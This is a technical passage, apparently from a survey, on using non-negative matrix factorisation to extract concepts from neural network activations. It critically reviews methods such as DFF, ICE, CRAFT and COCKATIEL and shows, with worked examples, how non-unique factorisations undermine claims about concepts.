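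With one component, DFF can try to outline the whole object, but it is not guaranteed to pick the object over the background. After a post-processing step that sharpened the masks, it scored 76% on the elephants and 70% on a set of pyramids, better than the earlier methods in the comparison. It did much worse than the best earlier method on the gymnast (52% against 94%), the Taj Mahal (51% against 91%) and the Statue of Liberty (62% against 94%). The paper calls the results comparable, which overstates DFF's performance on those three sets.

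The scoring method also penalises small parts. A mask that covers a quarter of the pixels cannot have an IoU above 4% with a part that covers 1% of them. In a test on aeroplanes, one component consistently located the wheels, but its IoU was at most 2%. Collins and colleagues blamed the coarse heat maps, and the fixed mask size probably contributed.

They also tested whether a single component could locate the common object in photographs of 20 classes, from aeroplanes to televisions. The resulting box was accurate enough 42.9% of the time, or 43.5% with post-processing. The best earlier method, which grouped the channels by clustering, reached 42.0%.

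These experiments show that a trained network's activations contain information about parts, even for objects such as pyramids that are not among ImageNet's classes. They are weaker evidence for NMF in particular, because Collins and colleagues did not run PCA or clustering on the same activations.

Other methods soon surpassed DFF at segmenting images. *SCOPS* (2019), which trains a network to divide objects into parts, outlined whole objects better than DFF in all seven classes it reported, with an average IoU of about 63% against 55% for DFF with post-processing. *Motion-supervised Co-Part Segmentation* (2020) objected that DFF needs all its images at once and so cannot process a single test image. This limitation comes from the published procedure more than from NMF, since anyone who keeps W can find the usages for a new image by non-negative least squares.

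### A game-playing agent

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used NMF to study a network that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies and collects a coin at the end of each level. The network outputs a probability for each action, and also a value that roughly estimates the chance of completing the level.

They first factorised activations from the third of the network's five convolutional layers. The table had one row for each position in a few thousand frames and one column for each of 32 channels. With r = 16, most components seemed to respond to something recognisable, such as coins or the ends of platforms. A few had less certain labels, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

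The researchers got more useful results with small r by factorising attributions. They multiplied each activation by the average slope of the value as all the layer's activations grew from zero to their actual levels. These attributions add up to the value minus what it would be if the whole layer were zero. Because attributions can be negative, the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows before running NMF, so that (3, −2) became (3, 0) and (0, 2). The components of this table therefore reflect how much activity affected the value, not just how strong it was.

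They then tested whether the network used these components. To remove a direction, they edited the next layer's weights so that the network ignored the part of every activation vector that lay along it. The original agent failed 0.37% of 10,000 levels by hitting a buzzsaw. Removing the buzzsaw direction raised this to 12.76% and hardly changed failures caused by enemies. This is much better evidence that the direction mattered than a heat map would be. But the edited network could still detect some buzzsaws, because the original agent failed 32.2% of levels when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible. The directions were also close to single channels, so removing one did almost the same as switching off one channel. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether NMF combines channels correctly.

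NMF returns r components whether or not they are interpretable. Two of the researchers rated eight components from each of several networks. On average, they judged 20% of the components interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in networks trained on 100,000. They described the ratings as subjective, and they could sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on.

A readable component can still mislead people about what an agent will do. The analysis found a component for coins, and coins usually had a positive effect on the value. Another team later moved the coin to random places, and the published agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In these levels, coins generally no longer had a positive effect on the value. One of the original researchers noted that the levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which may explain part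 of the change.

### From components to a class score

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2021) used NMF to explain why a network gives an image a particular class score. Its method, ICE, grew out of ACE, a 2019 method by Ghorbani and colleagues that clusters the activations of image segments and treats each cluster's centre as a concept. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-Negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), describes ICE as a rethinking of ACE. Later methods, including *CRAFT*, were designed to improve on ICE.

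ICE factorises images from one class at a time and keeps the directions W. For any image, it then writes the activations as

A = UWᵀ + E,

where U holds the usage scores and E is the residual, the part of the activations that the components miss. "Invertible" refers to the fact that UWᵀ has the same form as the original activations. A researcher can feed it into the rest of the network and see what the network would predict from the components alone.

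ICE measures how much a component matters by shifting the activations slightly forwards and backwards along the component's direction and averaging the rate at which the class score changes over many activations. This rate generally varies from one activation to another, but it is constant if the rest of the network is linear. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last layer before the network averages each channel over all positions and applies its final weights.

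Let g be the list of final weights for the class, with one entry per channel, and let b be the constant that the network adds. Write ū for the average usages over all positions and ē for the average residual. The score is then

s = Σₖ ūₖ · (Wᵀg)ₖ + ēᵀg + b.

The weight of component k is (Wᵀg)ₖ = Σⱼ Wⱼₖgⱼ, which is the same for every image. Multiplying it by the average usage gives the component's contribution to the score. The weight can be negative even though the component's direction has no negative entries, because g can have them.

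The toy table from the first section can serve as an image with three positions. Its directions are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), and its average usages are 2/3 and 1. If g = (0.5, 1, −0.5) and b = 0.2, the calculation is as follows.

| Component | Average usage | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The contributions and b add up to 1.03, which is exactly the network's score because this factorisation has no residual. Rescaling a component changes its weight but not its contribution.

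Suppose we add a residual of (0.3, −0.6, 0.2) to the activations at every position. This vector is perpendicular to both directions, so the best usages stay the same and the components still predict 1.03, but the network's actual score falls to 0.48. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* that the size of the reconstruction error limits the gap between the predicted and actual scores. In the linear case, the gap is at most the length of g times the length of ē.

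### How faithful the approximations were

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with PCA and with k-means clustering, which represents each position by the nearest of r cluster centres, like the vector quantisation in Lee and Seung's face experiment. They used two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and the other adjusted to recognise the 200 bird species in the CUB data set. For each class and each method, they fitted between 5 and 50 components in steps of 5, replaced the activations in the last convolutional block with their reconstructions, and recorded the new predictions. The evaluation took about 1,000 hours of computing.

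They measured how often the label stayed the same, considering only the top five classes, and the relative change in the score for the correct class. PCA was the most faithful on both measures, and clustering was the least. NMF was close to PCA but fell further behind as r increased. With 30 or more components, replacing the original network with the approximation reduced accuracy by 2 to 5% for both NMF and PCA.

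This order is unsurprising. PCA has the lowest possible squared error and, in this comparison, could also subtract an average first, which NMF cannot do. Clustering has only r different reconstructions for all the positions. PCA's lead still had to be tested, because a low error in the activations does not guarantee a small change in the score. That change depends only on the part of the error along g.

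*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) found a similar order on three more recent networks, with PCA reconstructing activations best, followed by NMF. However, PCA's components were highly unstable, while those of NMF and k-means were the most stable. *FACE* (2025) showed that counting how many labels stay the same after reconstruction can hide errors. For English springer spaniels, reconstructions from ICE kept the right label but gave class probabilities far from the original ones.

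### Whether people could recognise the components

In ICE's human study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could tell what the images for a component had in common. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 157 completed the survey. Each saw components from one of the three methods in one of three settings, or about 17 people per group.

In each trial, a participant saw an image with one component's region highlighted, next to five candidate components from the same class. Each candidate appeared as five example images with its region highlighted. The participant had to pick the matching candidate and then describe each candidate in one or two words. Five practice images came before the 15 test images. The researchers fitted ten components per class and used the five with the highest weights. They chose test images that strongly activated the target component, and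 excluded participants who scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing.

| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA | p-value, NMF against k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.019 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 1.00 |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001 in each), but it beat k-means significantly only with Inception-V3. The paper also reports that k-means beat PCA, but with Inception-V3 that difference was not significant (p = 0.754). The cautious version of the paper's conclusion, that NMF components are at least as interpretable as clusters, is well supported, but the study does not show that they are generally more interpretable.

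The design may have put PCA at a disadvantage. A PCA component has a positive and a negative end, but the example images were all ones with high scores, so participants probably saw only one end of each component.

Participants' impressions poorly reflected their accuracy. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, people who saw PCA components were right 37.8% of the time and reported 78.3% confidence. Those who saw NMF components were right about twice as often and reported 77.7% confidence. Ratings of understanding and satisfaction also differed little between methods in most cases. The one- or two-word descriptions agreed significantly more for NMF than for PCA on the bird images, but not in the two ImageNet settings.

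The two experiments suggest that NMF was a reasonable compromise, since it was almost as faithful as PCA and its components were at least as easy to recognise as those from clustering. But the matching task tests only whether a component looks consistent. If a component always highlighted the grass behind dogs, a participant could match it perfectly while wrongly calling it "dog".

### Each r gives a different set of components

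To explain why NMF fell behind PCA in fidelity at higher r, Zhang and colleagues noted that NMF finds a new set of directions each time r increases, whereas PCA keeps its existing directions and adds one. As a result, an explanation with ten NMF components is generally not the nine-component explanation with one more concept added.

The toy image shows how much the concepts can change with r. With r = 1, the best direction is about (0.27, 0.42, 0.86), the same as the first PCA direction, and it contributes 0.46 to the class score. With r = 2, PCA keeps this direction and adds another that contributes 0.37, while NMF replaces the original direction with the two in the earlier table, which contribute 1.33 and −0.5. The NMF explanation therefore changes from one concept that slightly favours the class to one that strongly favours it and another that opposes it, even though each run found the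 best factorisation for its r.

The DFF experiments on photographs of motorbikes, 60% of which also contained people, gave a similar result. With two components, Collins and colleagues found one that matched wheels and one that matched people. With three, they found two for wheels and one that barely overlapped with headlights, but none for people. With four, a component for people appeared again. The overlap with people was only about 10% each time, so this is weak evidence about any single component. But it shows that a concept's absence at one value of r is a poor reason to think the network lacks it.

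A researcher can check whether a chosen r gives stable directions by refitting NMF with part of the data left out. *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026) did this for attendance records, leaving out each year's events in turn for every r from 2 to 7. It compared the directions, measured how well they reconstructed the missing year, and settled on three components. The same test would work with groups of images in place of years.

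The best r also depends on how people will use the components. DFF matched hand-labelled parts best with three to five, and ICE's human study used ten. *ConSim* (2025), which measures how well explanations help a language model predict a classifier's outputs, tried between 3 and 500 components and chose the number on separate validation samples. The best number was often very high, probably because the explanations showed only the most important components. Some NMF runs with many components did not finish in the time allowed.

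## CRAFT and its successors: from components to explanations of predictions

Researchers often explain an image classifier's prediction with a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that such maps helped people spot biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. One possible reason is that a heat map shows where a network responded, but not what it responded to. Fel, Picard and colleagues designed CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) to supply this missing information with NMF components. They released it in 2022 and published it at a conference in 2023. Many later systems follow its procedure closely.

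### From predictions to a concept bank

CRAFT explains one class at a time. It starts from the images that the network assigns to the class, whatever their labels, so the data includes images that the network misclassified. In the opening example of *CRAFT*, a ResNet-50 classifies a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential components respond to dirt and to ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

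The extraction has four steps:

1. Cut crops from the images and resize them to the network's input size.
2. Run each crop through the network up to the chosen layer, and average each channel over all positions. Each crop gives one row of A.
3. Run NMF on A. Fel and colleagues used r = 25 in all their experiments.
4. For a new image, keep W and find the usages by non-negative least squares.

CRAFT shows what a component responds to by displaying the crops with the highest usages of that component. It can also generate a synthetic image whose activations point strongly along the component's direction.

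The earlier method ACE cut out irregular segments and filled the area around them with a fixed value, which could create artefacts. CRAFT uses rectangular crops because training for many modern networks already includes crops.

After the averaging in step 2, a row describes what a crop contains but not where. ICE's table doesn't record positions either, although *CRAFT* presents the lack of positions as an advantage over ICE, arguing that factorising single positions would separate grass at the bottom of an image from grass at the top. A drawback of averaging is that it can remove zeros that would have made the factorisation unique.

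### Splitting a component at an earlier layer

A classifier has to separate the classes by the time it reaches its final layer, and in doing so it tends to merge the activations of images from the same class. Concepts that were distinct in an earlier layer may then end up in one component. If a component is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that use it most, computes their activations in an earlier layer, and runs NMF again. With 2,000 crops, the second table would have 200 rows. This repeated factorisation is the "recursive" part of CRAFT's name, and it gives a hierarchy of concepts and sub-concepts.

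The procedure does not make the new components add up to the old one. They belong to a different layer with different channels, and they describe everything in the selected crops, including things unrelated to the original component. NMF would also split a component that was already simple.

### How much a component matters

To estimate a component's importance, CRAFT changes its usages and watches the network's output. It multiplies each usage by a random mask between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations as (U ⊙ M)Wᵀ, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and feeds them into the rest of the network. Let Y be the resulting output. The total Sobol index of component k is

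Sₖ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mₖ)] / Var(Y).

To compute the numerator, we hold the other masks fixed, measure how much Y varies as Mₖ changes, and average this over many settings of the other masks. In practice, CRAFT estimates the numerator from the squared change in the output when only one mask changes.

The word "total" means the index includes interactions. Suppose the output is M₁M₂, which is high only when both components are present. Each component then has an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. The two indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both.

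If the rest of the network is linear, component k's index is Sₖ = cₖ² / Σⱼ cⱼ², where cₖ is the component's contribution to the score, as in ICE. In the toy image from the previous section, the contributions were 1.33 and −0.5, which give indices of 0.88 and 0.12. The second component counts against the class, but squaring removes the sign, so a Sobol index alone cannot show whether a component supports or opposes a prediction.

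These indices also describe the network's behaviour on rebuilt activations, which can differ from its behaviour on the real ones. *FACE* reports that a ResNet-34 correctly classified only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions for the class "Train".

### Tracing a component back to the pixels

CRAFT also produces a heat map for each component. Most heat-map methods require calculating how a small change in the pixels would change the quantity of interest, in this case a component's usage. The network's gradients give the effect of the pixels on the activations. Calculating how the activations affect U is difficult because U comes from an optimisation rather than a formula.

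The pseudo-inverse of Wᵀ solves the least-squares problem without the sign constraint, so it can give the wrong effect of a change in the activations on the usages. In the earlier example with directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), non-negative least squares gave the activations (6, 1, 0) usages of 2.6 and 0. A small increase in channel 3 leaves the second usage at zero, whereas the pseudo-inverse would give a rise of 0.31 for every unit added.

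The KKT conditions give the correct answer. *CRAFT* writes them as a system of equations:

(UWᵀ − A)W = Ū, (WUᵀ − Aᵀ)U = W̄, Ū ⊙ U = 0, W̄ ⊙ W = 0.

The dual variables, Ū and W̄, are tables that hold the slopes of the error (or half the slopes, depending on how the error is scaled). All the equations must still hold after a small change in A, so we can differentiate them and solve for the change in U. The implicit function theorem justifies this step, which avoids differentiating through every round of the solver.

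In the example, component 2 has a usage of 0 and a dual variable of 1.6. Their product must remain zero, so a small change in the activations leaves the usage at 0. Component 1 has a positive usage, so its dual variable must stay at zero. Its usage is therefore (2a₁ + a₂)/5, where a₁ and a₂ are the first two activations, and its derivatives with respect to the three channels are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

The equations do not determine a single derivative for the full factorisation, because rescaling a component can leave the product unchanged. This problem disappears when W is fixed, as it is for a new image, if the directions are linearly independent. The derivative can also fail to exist when a usage and its dual variable are both zero, that is, when a component is about to come into use.

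The NMF routine in the Python library scikit-learn does not compute the dual variables, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver based on ADMM. It alternates between solving for U and W, and keeps two copies of the table it is solving for. One copy may have negative entries and is fitted to A, while the other must be non-negative. The solver adds up the differences between the copies and uses the running total to push them together.

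A problem with one unknown, minimising ½(u + 1)² with u ≥ 0, shows why this helps. The answer is u = 0, where the slope is 1. Starting from zero, with a penalty weight of 1, the unconstrained copy takes the values −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125, while the running total takes the values −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875. The copy approaches 0, and the total approaches −1, which is the slope with its sign reversed. ADMM therefore produces the dual variables as it solves the problem. Fel and colleagues started it from scikit-learn's U and W, which made the dual variables converge considerably faster.

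### Whether the explanations helped people

The main human study followed an existing benchmark. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation. They then predicted the classifier's output on seven new images without any explanation. The usefulness score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

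In the first of three tasks, participants had to discover a bias in a classifier that told huskies from wolves. The second task used leaves, which non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used red foxes and kit foxes, and its aim was to understand complicated failures. The concept explanations were tested with 84, 87 and 79 participants on the three tasks respectively, all from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

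| Task | ACE | CRAFT without heat maps | CRAFT | Best heat-map method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

For huskies and wolves, accuracy was much higher with CRAFT, averaging about 94% compared with 62% without explanations. For leaves, CRAFT beat the best ordinary heat maps by only about one percentage point. With a few dozen people in each group, that difference is too small to show that CRAFT is better. No method scored above 1 on the foxes. People who had seen CRAFT's explanations were right 52% of the time, compared with 60% for those who had seen none, so the explanations may have misled them.

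CRAFT beat ACE on every task, but this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from NMF. The two methods also differ in how they cut up the images and rank the components.

A separate study with 73 volunteers tested the recursive step. In one part, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to pick the one from a different concept. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

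| Participants | Correct for concepts | Correct for sub-concepts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 machine learning experts | 70.2% | 74.8% | 0.18 |
| 37 others | 61.1% | 67.0% | 0.043 |

Concepts and sub-concepts were both fairly coherent, with weak evidence that sub-concepts were more coherent. In the other part, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two groups it fitted better. Both sets of participants picked the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This test is less demanding, because a smaller group of similar crops would probably look like a better match even if the network did not distinguish the sub-concept from the rest of the concept.

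### What the low variance between runs measured

According to an appendix to *CRAFT*, the exact NMF problem is NP-hard, and alternating with ADMM may give non-unique solutions. The appendix cites the "low variance" between runs in the paper's section 4.3 as reassurance, but cautions that nothing formally guarantees uniqueness. It suggests sparsity constraints and regularisation as possible improvements.

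The solver is not the only source of non-uniqueness, since even a perfect one could return either factorisation of the four-crop table.

Section 4.3 tests whether Sobol indices rank the components better than TCAV, an older score based on the slope of the output along a direction. It doesn't compare the directions themselves. For a deletion curve, Fel and colleagues removed components in order of importance and recorded the class score after each removal. For an insertion curve, they started with no components and added them back. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. Sobol indices gave steeper curves than TCAV, including when the components came from PCA or two other methods.

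The curves were computed with five seeds, using 100,000 ImageNet images each time, and the variance between runs is the spread of these curves. A small spread shows that the average effect of removing the top components is reproducible, but not that each run found the same components.

The four-crop table makes the difference clear. Suppose the class score is channel 1 plus twice channel 2 plus channel 3. In both factorisations, the average contributions of components 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 3 and 4, and the average Sobol indices also agree. Removing the components in order of importance gives these average scores:

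| Components removed | Factorisation 1 | Factorisation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

The two factorisations have no direction in common, but their deletion curves are identical. The curves match exactly because this score depends on channels 1 and 3 in the same way. In a real network they would probably differ a little. A deletion curve depends only on how much each component contributes, and very different directions can make similar contributions.

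New seeds might not have revealed other factorisations anyway. According to the paper, scikit-learn starts from a randomised SVD, which usually gives almost the same singular vectors each time, so runs on the same crops would begin in nearly the same place.

A test of stability has to compare the directions themselves. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) does this for photographs of faces. It splits the photographs into two halves, adds noise to one, runs NMF on each and measures the distances between the basis images. It also compares runs on the same data with different seeds. The basis images gradually became unstable as the number of components increased to 72.

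### Comparing ways to extract components

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the concept directions found by k-means clustering, PCA and NMF. They treated the three methods as versions of the same problem, with different constraints on U and W. They applied each method to the second-to-last layer of three image networks and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes.

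To measure stability, they ran each method on different subsets of 1,000 images, found the best pairing of components across subsets, and compared the paired directions by cosine similarity. The ranges below cover the three networks. A lower stability score means the directions changed less.

| Method | Relative error | Share of usages at zero | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54–0.73 | 0% | 0.38–0.43 |
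| NMF | 0.57–0.75 | 44–68% | 0.14–0.17 |
| K-means | 0.66–0.84 | 95% | 0.04–0.08 |

NMF's error was only slightly above PCA's, so better optimisation could not have lowered it much. But if the relative error is the norm of the error divided by the norm of A, NMF left about 32% to 56% of the squared activations unexplained.

The stability scores are better evidence than the spread of deletion curves because they compare the directions themselves, but they are hard to interpret. If the score is one minus the cosine, NMF's score of 0.15 means that matched directions had an average cosine of about 0.85. The two factorisations of the four-crop table share no direction, yet the same calculation gives them a score of 0.25. A score of 0.15 could therefore mean that every component moved a little, or that most stayed the same and a few changed completely. K-means was clearly more stable than NMF but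 had a larger error.

The same paper also proves that four methods of measuring importance rank components optimally for deletion and insertion curves in the second-to-last layer, where the score is linear in the activations. The four do not include Sobol indices, but they do include occlusion, which removes one component at a time, and gradient times input, which in this layer equals the component's contribution.

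This is because the formula squares each contribution, so Sobol indices ignore its sign. Suppose three components contribute 3, 1 and −2, for a score of 2. Sobol indices would rank them 3, −2, 1, and removing them in that order gives scores of −1, 1 and 0. Removing them in order of contribution gives a lower curve, with scores of −1, −2 and 0. The two rankings for a single image would be the same if no component opposed the class. Sobol indices may still be useful in earlier layers, where components interact, but in the last layers it is simpler and better to rank components by contribution, which keeps the sign.

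Fel and colleagues then used contributions to study individual images. In the "lemon" class, the texture of the peel was the most important component in 90% of images. When a component for piles of round yellow objects was the most important, the network was right only 40% of the time. The components also suggested reasons for particular errors, such as mistaking an orange for a lemon because of its peel.

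### From images to text

*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) adapts CRAFT to text classifiers. It uses NMF and Sobol indices as CRAFT does. Each row of A describes an excerpt, which can be a whole text, a sentence or a clause. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues judged single words too unfocused to explain much.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, and placed a ReLU after the first layer of its classification head to make the activations non-negative. The components therefore describe a classifier with an altered head, and another model without such a layer would need a similar change.

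Jourdan and colleagues find which words contribute to a component's usage by removing a word or clause and measuring how much the usage falls. This avoids taking gradients through the transformer. Their formula, as written, fits each component to the activations separately, which can give a different usage from fitting all the components together. In the earlier example with activations (6, 1, 0), component 2 has a usage of 0.1 when fitted alone but 0 when fitted together with component 1.

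One experiment used 994 beer reviews in which people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. The classifier had learned only to predict whether the overall rating was above 3. For each aspect, the researchers looked for the component whose selected text best matched the marked passages. They scored the match by F1, which combines precision (the share of selected text that people had marked) with recall (the share of marked text that was selected).

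| Method | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCKATIEL, 20 components | 40.6 | 58.4 | 47.0 |
| ConRAT, the best earlier method | 43.8 | 39.7 | 40.9 |

COCKATIEL had the higher F1, but these averages don't support the paper's statement that it also had higher precision. Jourdan and colleagues also chose the best component for each aspect using the same annotations they used for scoring, which favours a method with many components to choose from. The result shows that some components line up with topics people recognise, even though the classifier never saw labels for those topics, but it doesn't show that the classifier relied on them.

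Deletion and insertion curves on film reviews showed that removing components in the order of their Sobol indices changed the output faster than removing them in random order, and much faster than in reverse order. The researchers named the components by hand, with labels such as "the worst movie" and "middling movie", and acknowledged that another reader might choose different names.

### Components as parts of other systems

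In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) use CRAFT's components to explain a classifier's uncertainty rather than its class scores. They run the classifier repeatedly with random units switched off to measure how uncertain its predictions are, then divide the inputs into certain and uncertain groups. They run NMF separately on each group, which gives two concept banks, and use Sobol indices to estimate how much each component affects the uncertainty.

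In one test, a system had to remove distorted images from a set of dog photographs while keeping unfamiliar but usable ones. It was scored by the area under a curve of how many useful images remained, with higher scores being better. Ranking images by how much they used noise-related components scored 88.4 on average, compared with 86.1 for ranking by the Sobol importance of those components and 79.9 for ranking by the classifier's total uncertainty. However, the component-based rankings used information that the uncertainty baseline lacked, because a small classifier trained to recognise distorted patches picked out the noise-related components, standing in for a person.

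Raw usages did better than Sobol indices. Roberts and colleagues suspect that when an input is already very uncertain, changing one component hardly affects the uncertainty, so there is little variation from which to calculate the index.

Another experiment used a BERT language model that predicts occupations from biographies. Among the uncertain cases the model had labelled "physician", the most important component had a correlation of 0.3 with gender. Removing this component improved a standard measure of gender bias by 0.0027. The improvement was small, but correcting every false "physician" prediction would have improved the measure by only 0.0069.

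In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) made the components part of the classifier. Their system, G-CBM, finds 6 to 16 components in overlapping image patches and freezes them. For each new image, it computes the usages by non-negative least squares, sets those below a threshold to zero, and builds a graph with one node per component. A graph attention network, which learns how much each node should draw on the others, makes the prediction. The threshold is applied to raw usages, so its effect depends on how each component is scaled.

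Hossain and colleagues compared G-CBM with ordinary networks by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With ResNet-50, G-CBM's AUC was on average 3.7% higher over three sets of skin images and one set of vehicles. On PH2, a set of 200 skin images, AUC rose from 0.903 to 0.960, although G-CBM used on average only two of ten components per image. The PH2 comparison used about 30 test images. With MobileNet-V2, G-CBM did worse than the ordinary network on all four data sets, so the components don't reliably improve accuracy.

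A prediction that uses two components may depend on more than those two concepts, because each node holds an average of the patches' original activations, weighted by how much each patch uses the component. Activity that the factorisation did not capture can therefore still reach the classifier through the node. If a node for a lesion's border also carries information about colour, its importance score will include both.

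Hossain and colleagues found that removing the top-ranked nodes first gave an area under the deletion curve 10 to 16 points lower than removing nodes in random order, so the ranking reflects the classifier's behaviour. To locate a component in the image, they treat its usages as constants because, they argue, non-negative least squares is not differentiable. This seems stricter than necessary, since CRAFT uses implicit differentiation, and the derivative exists except where a component is about to come into use or drop out.

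*CPG-PAD* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses components directly in training a detector of attempts to fool face recognition with photographs, videos or masks. The method factorises activations from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, using semi-NMF because some of the activations are negative. It then turns the usages into heat maps and trains the detector to reproduce them, so a different factorisation of the same activations would give the detector different heat maps to learn.

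## What non-uniqueness does to claims about concepts

Researchers factorise a layer's activations so they can claim that an image contains a concept, that a concept caused a prediction, or that deleting a direction deletes a concept. The four-crop table is a good test of such claims because it has only two exact factorisations with three components. If a claim is true in one and false in the other, we can't determine whether it is true from the activations alone.

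### Whether an input contains a concept

In factorisation 1, crops 2, 3 and 4 all use the direction (2, 1, 0, 1). A researcher might look at these crops, decide that they all show a wheel, and report that crop 1 contains no wheel. Factorisation 2 has no component with that direction. Its most widely used direction is (0, 1, 2, 1), which appears in crops 1, 3 and 4, so a second researcher would look for what those three crops have in common.

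When the alternative factorisations form a continuous range, as they do for the table [[5, 4], [4, 5]], a concept's weight in an input can shrink gradually to zero across that range.

Some claims of this kind hold whichever factorisation is used. The table has only two exact three-component factorisations, and crops 1 and 2 share no component in either.

### Whether a concept caused a prediction

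Suppose the network's output is the activation in channel 1. The formula that ICE uses for a linear last layer then gives each component a weight equal to the first entry of its direction.

| Component | Direction in factorisation 1 | Weight | Direction in factorisation 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 0 | (2, 0, 0, 2) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 2, 2, 0) | 0 | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 0 |

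Multiplying each weight by the usage gives the contributions of components 1, 2 and 3 to the output for each crop:

| Crop | Output | Contributions in factorisation 1 | Contributions in factorisation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0, 0, 4 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 0 |

For crop 3, the whole output of 2 comes from component 3 in factorisation 1 and from component 1 in factorisation 2. The reconstruction, the error and the prediction are the same in both factorisations. Crops 3 and 4 also get their output for the same reason in factorisation 1 but for different reasons in factorisation 2. Sobol indices would not help, because for crop 3 they are (0, 0, 1) in factorisation 1 and (1, 0, 0) in factorisation 2.

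Intervening on the network seems like the obvious way to decide whether a feature is meaningful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, suggests three checks. Removing the feature should remove the behaviour (necessity), activating it alone should produce the behaviour (sufficiency), and its effects should match the concept and nothing else (specificity).

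Both explanations of crop 3 pass the first two checks. Subtracting either (2, 1, 0, 1) or (2, 0, 0, 2) from the crop's activations lowers the output from 2 to 0, and either vector on its own gives an output of 2. Specificity depends on which channels the network's other outputs use. Subtracting (2, 1, 0, 1) also lowers channels 2 and 4 by 1 each, while subtracting (2, 0, 0, 2) leaves channel 2 unchanged and lowers channel 4 by 2. The second vector therefore looks more specific if another output uses channel 2, and the first does if another output uses channel 4. The intervention shows whether subtracting a vector changes the output, but not whether that vector is the right unit to talk about.

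In real networks too, the concept ranked most important can depend on the method. For rabbit images classified by a ResNet-34, the most important concept is the head according to CRAFT and the fur on the body according to *FACE*. These are not equally good solutions to the same factorisation problem, because FACE also penalises changes in the predictions.

### How many concepts a network has

The user chooses the number of components, so "the network uses 25 concepts for this class" may only mean that someone ran NMF with r = 25. The four-crop table can be factorised exactly with three components, and also with four, since each crop can serve as its own direction. Its ordinary rank is 3, so an exact factorisation needs at least three components, but there is no maximum.

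Counting only the components that affect the output doesn't fix the problem. In the example above, the output depends on one component in factorisation 1 and two in factorisation 2.

### Whether two networks share a concept

Suppose two networks produce the same four-crop table from the same images, but one team finds factorisation 1 and another finds factorisation 2. The two factorisations share no direction, so the teams might conclude that the networks learned different concepts, even though the activations are identical.

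In practice the channels of two networks do not correspond to each other, so their components have to be compared some other way, such as by their usages across a shared set of images. Comparing usages doesn't help here, because no column of usages in factorisation 1 is proportional to any column in factorisation 2. The two teams would agree on the space that the usage columns span, which is the column space of A. Comparing spaces can show that two layers carry the same information about these images, but it gives no information about individual concepts.

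### Whether removing a direction removes the concept

There are two common ways to remove a component, and they can give different results even within one factorisation. One subtracts the component's contribution, which is its usage times its direction. The other, used in the CoinRun experiment, projects the component out by deleting whatever part of the activation vector lies along its direction.

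In factorisation 1, crop 1 does not use the direction (2, 1, 0, 1), so subtracting its contribution changes nothing. Projecting the direction out turns the crop's activations from (0, 2, 4, 2) into about (−1.33, 1.33, 4, 1.33), because they are not perpendicular to it. The output falls from 0 to −1.33, even though the crop does not contain the concept according to the usage table.

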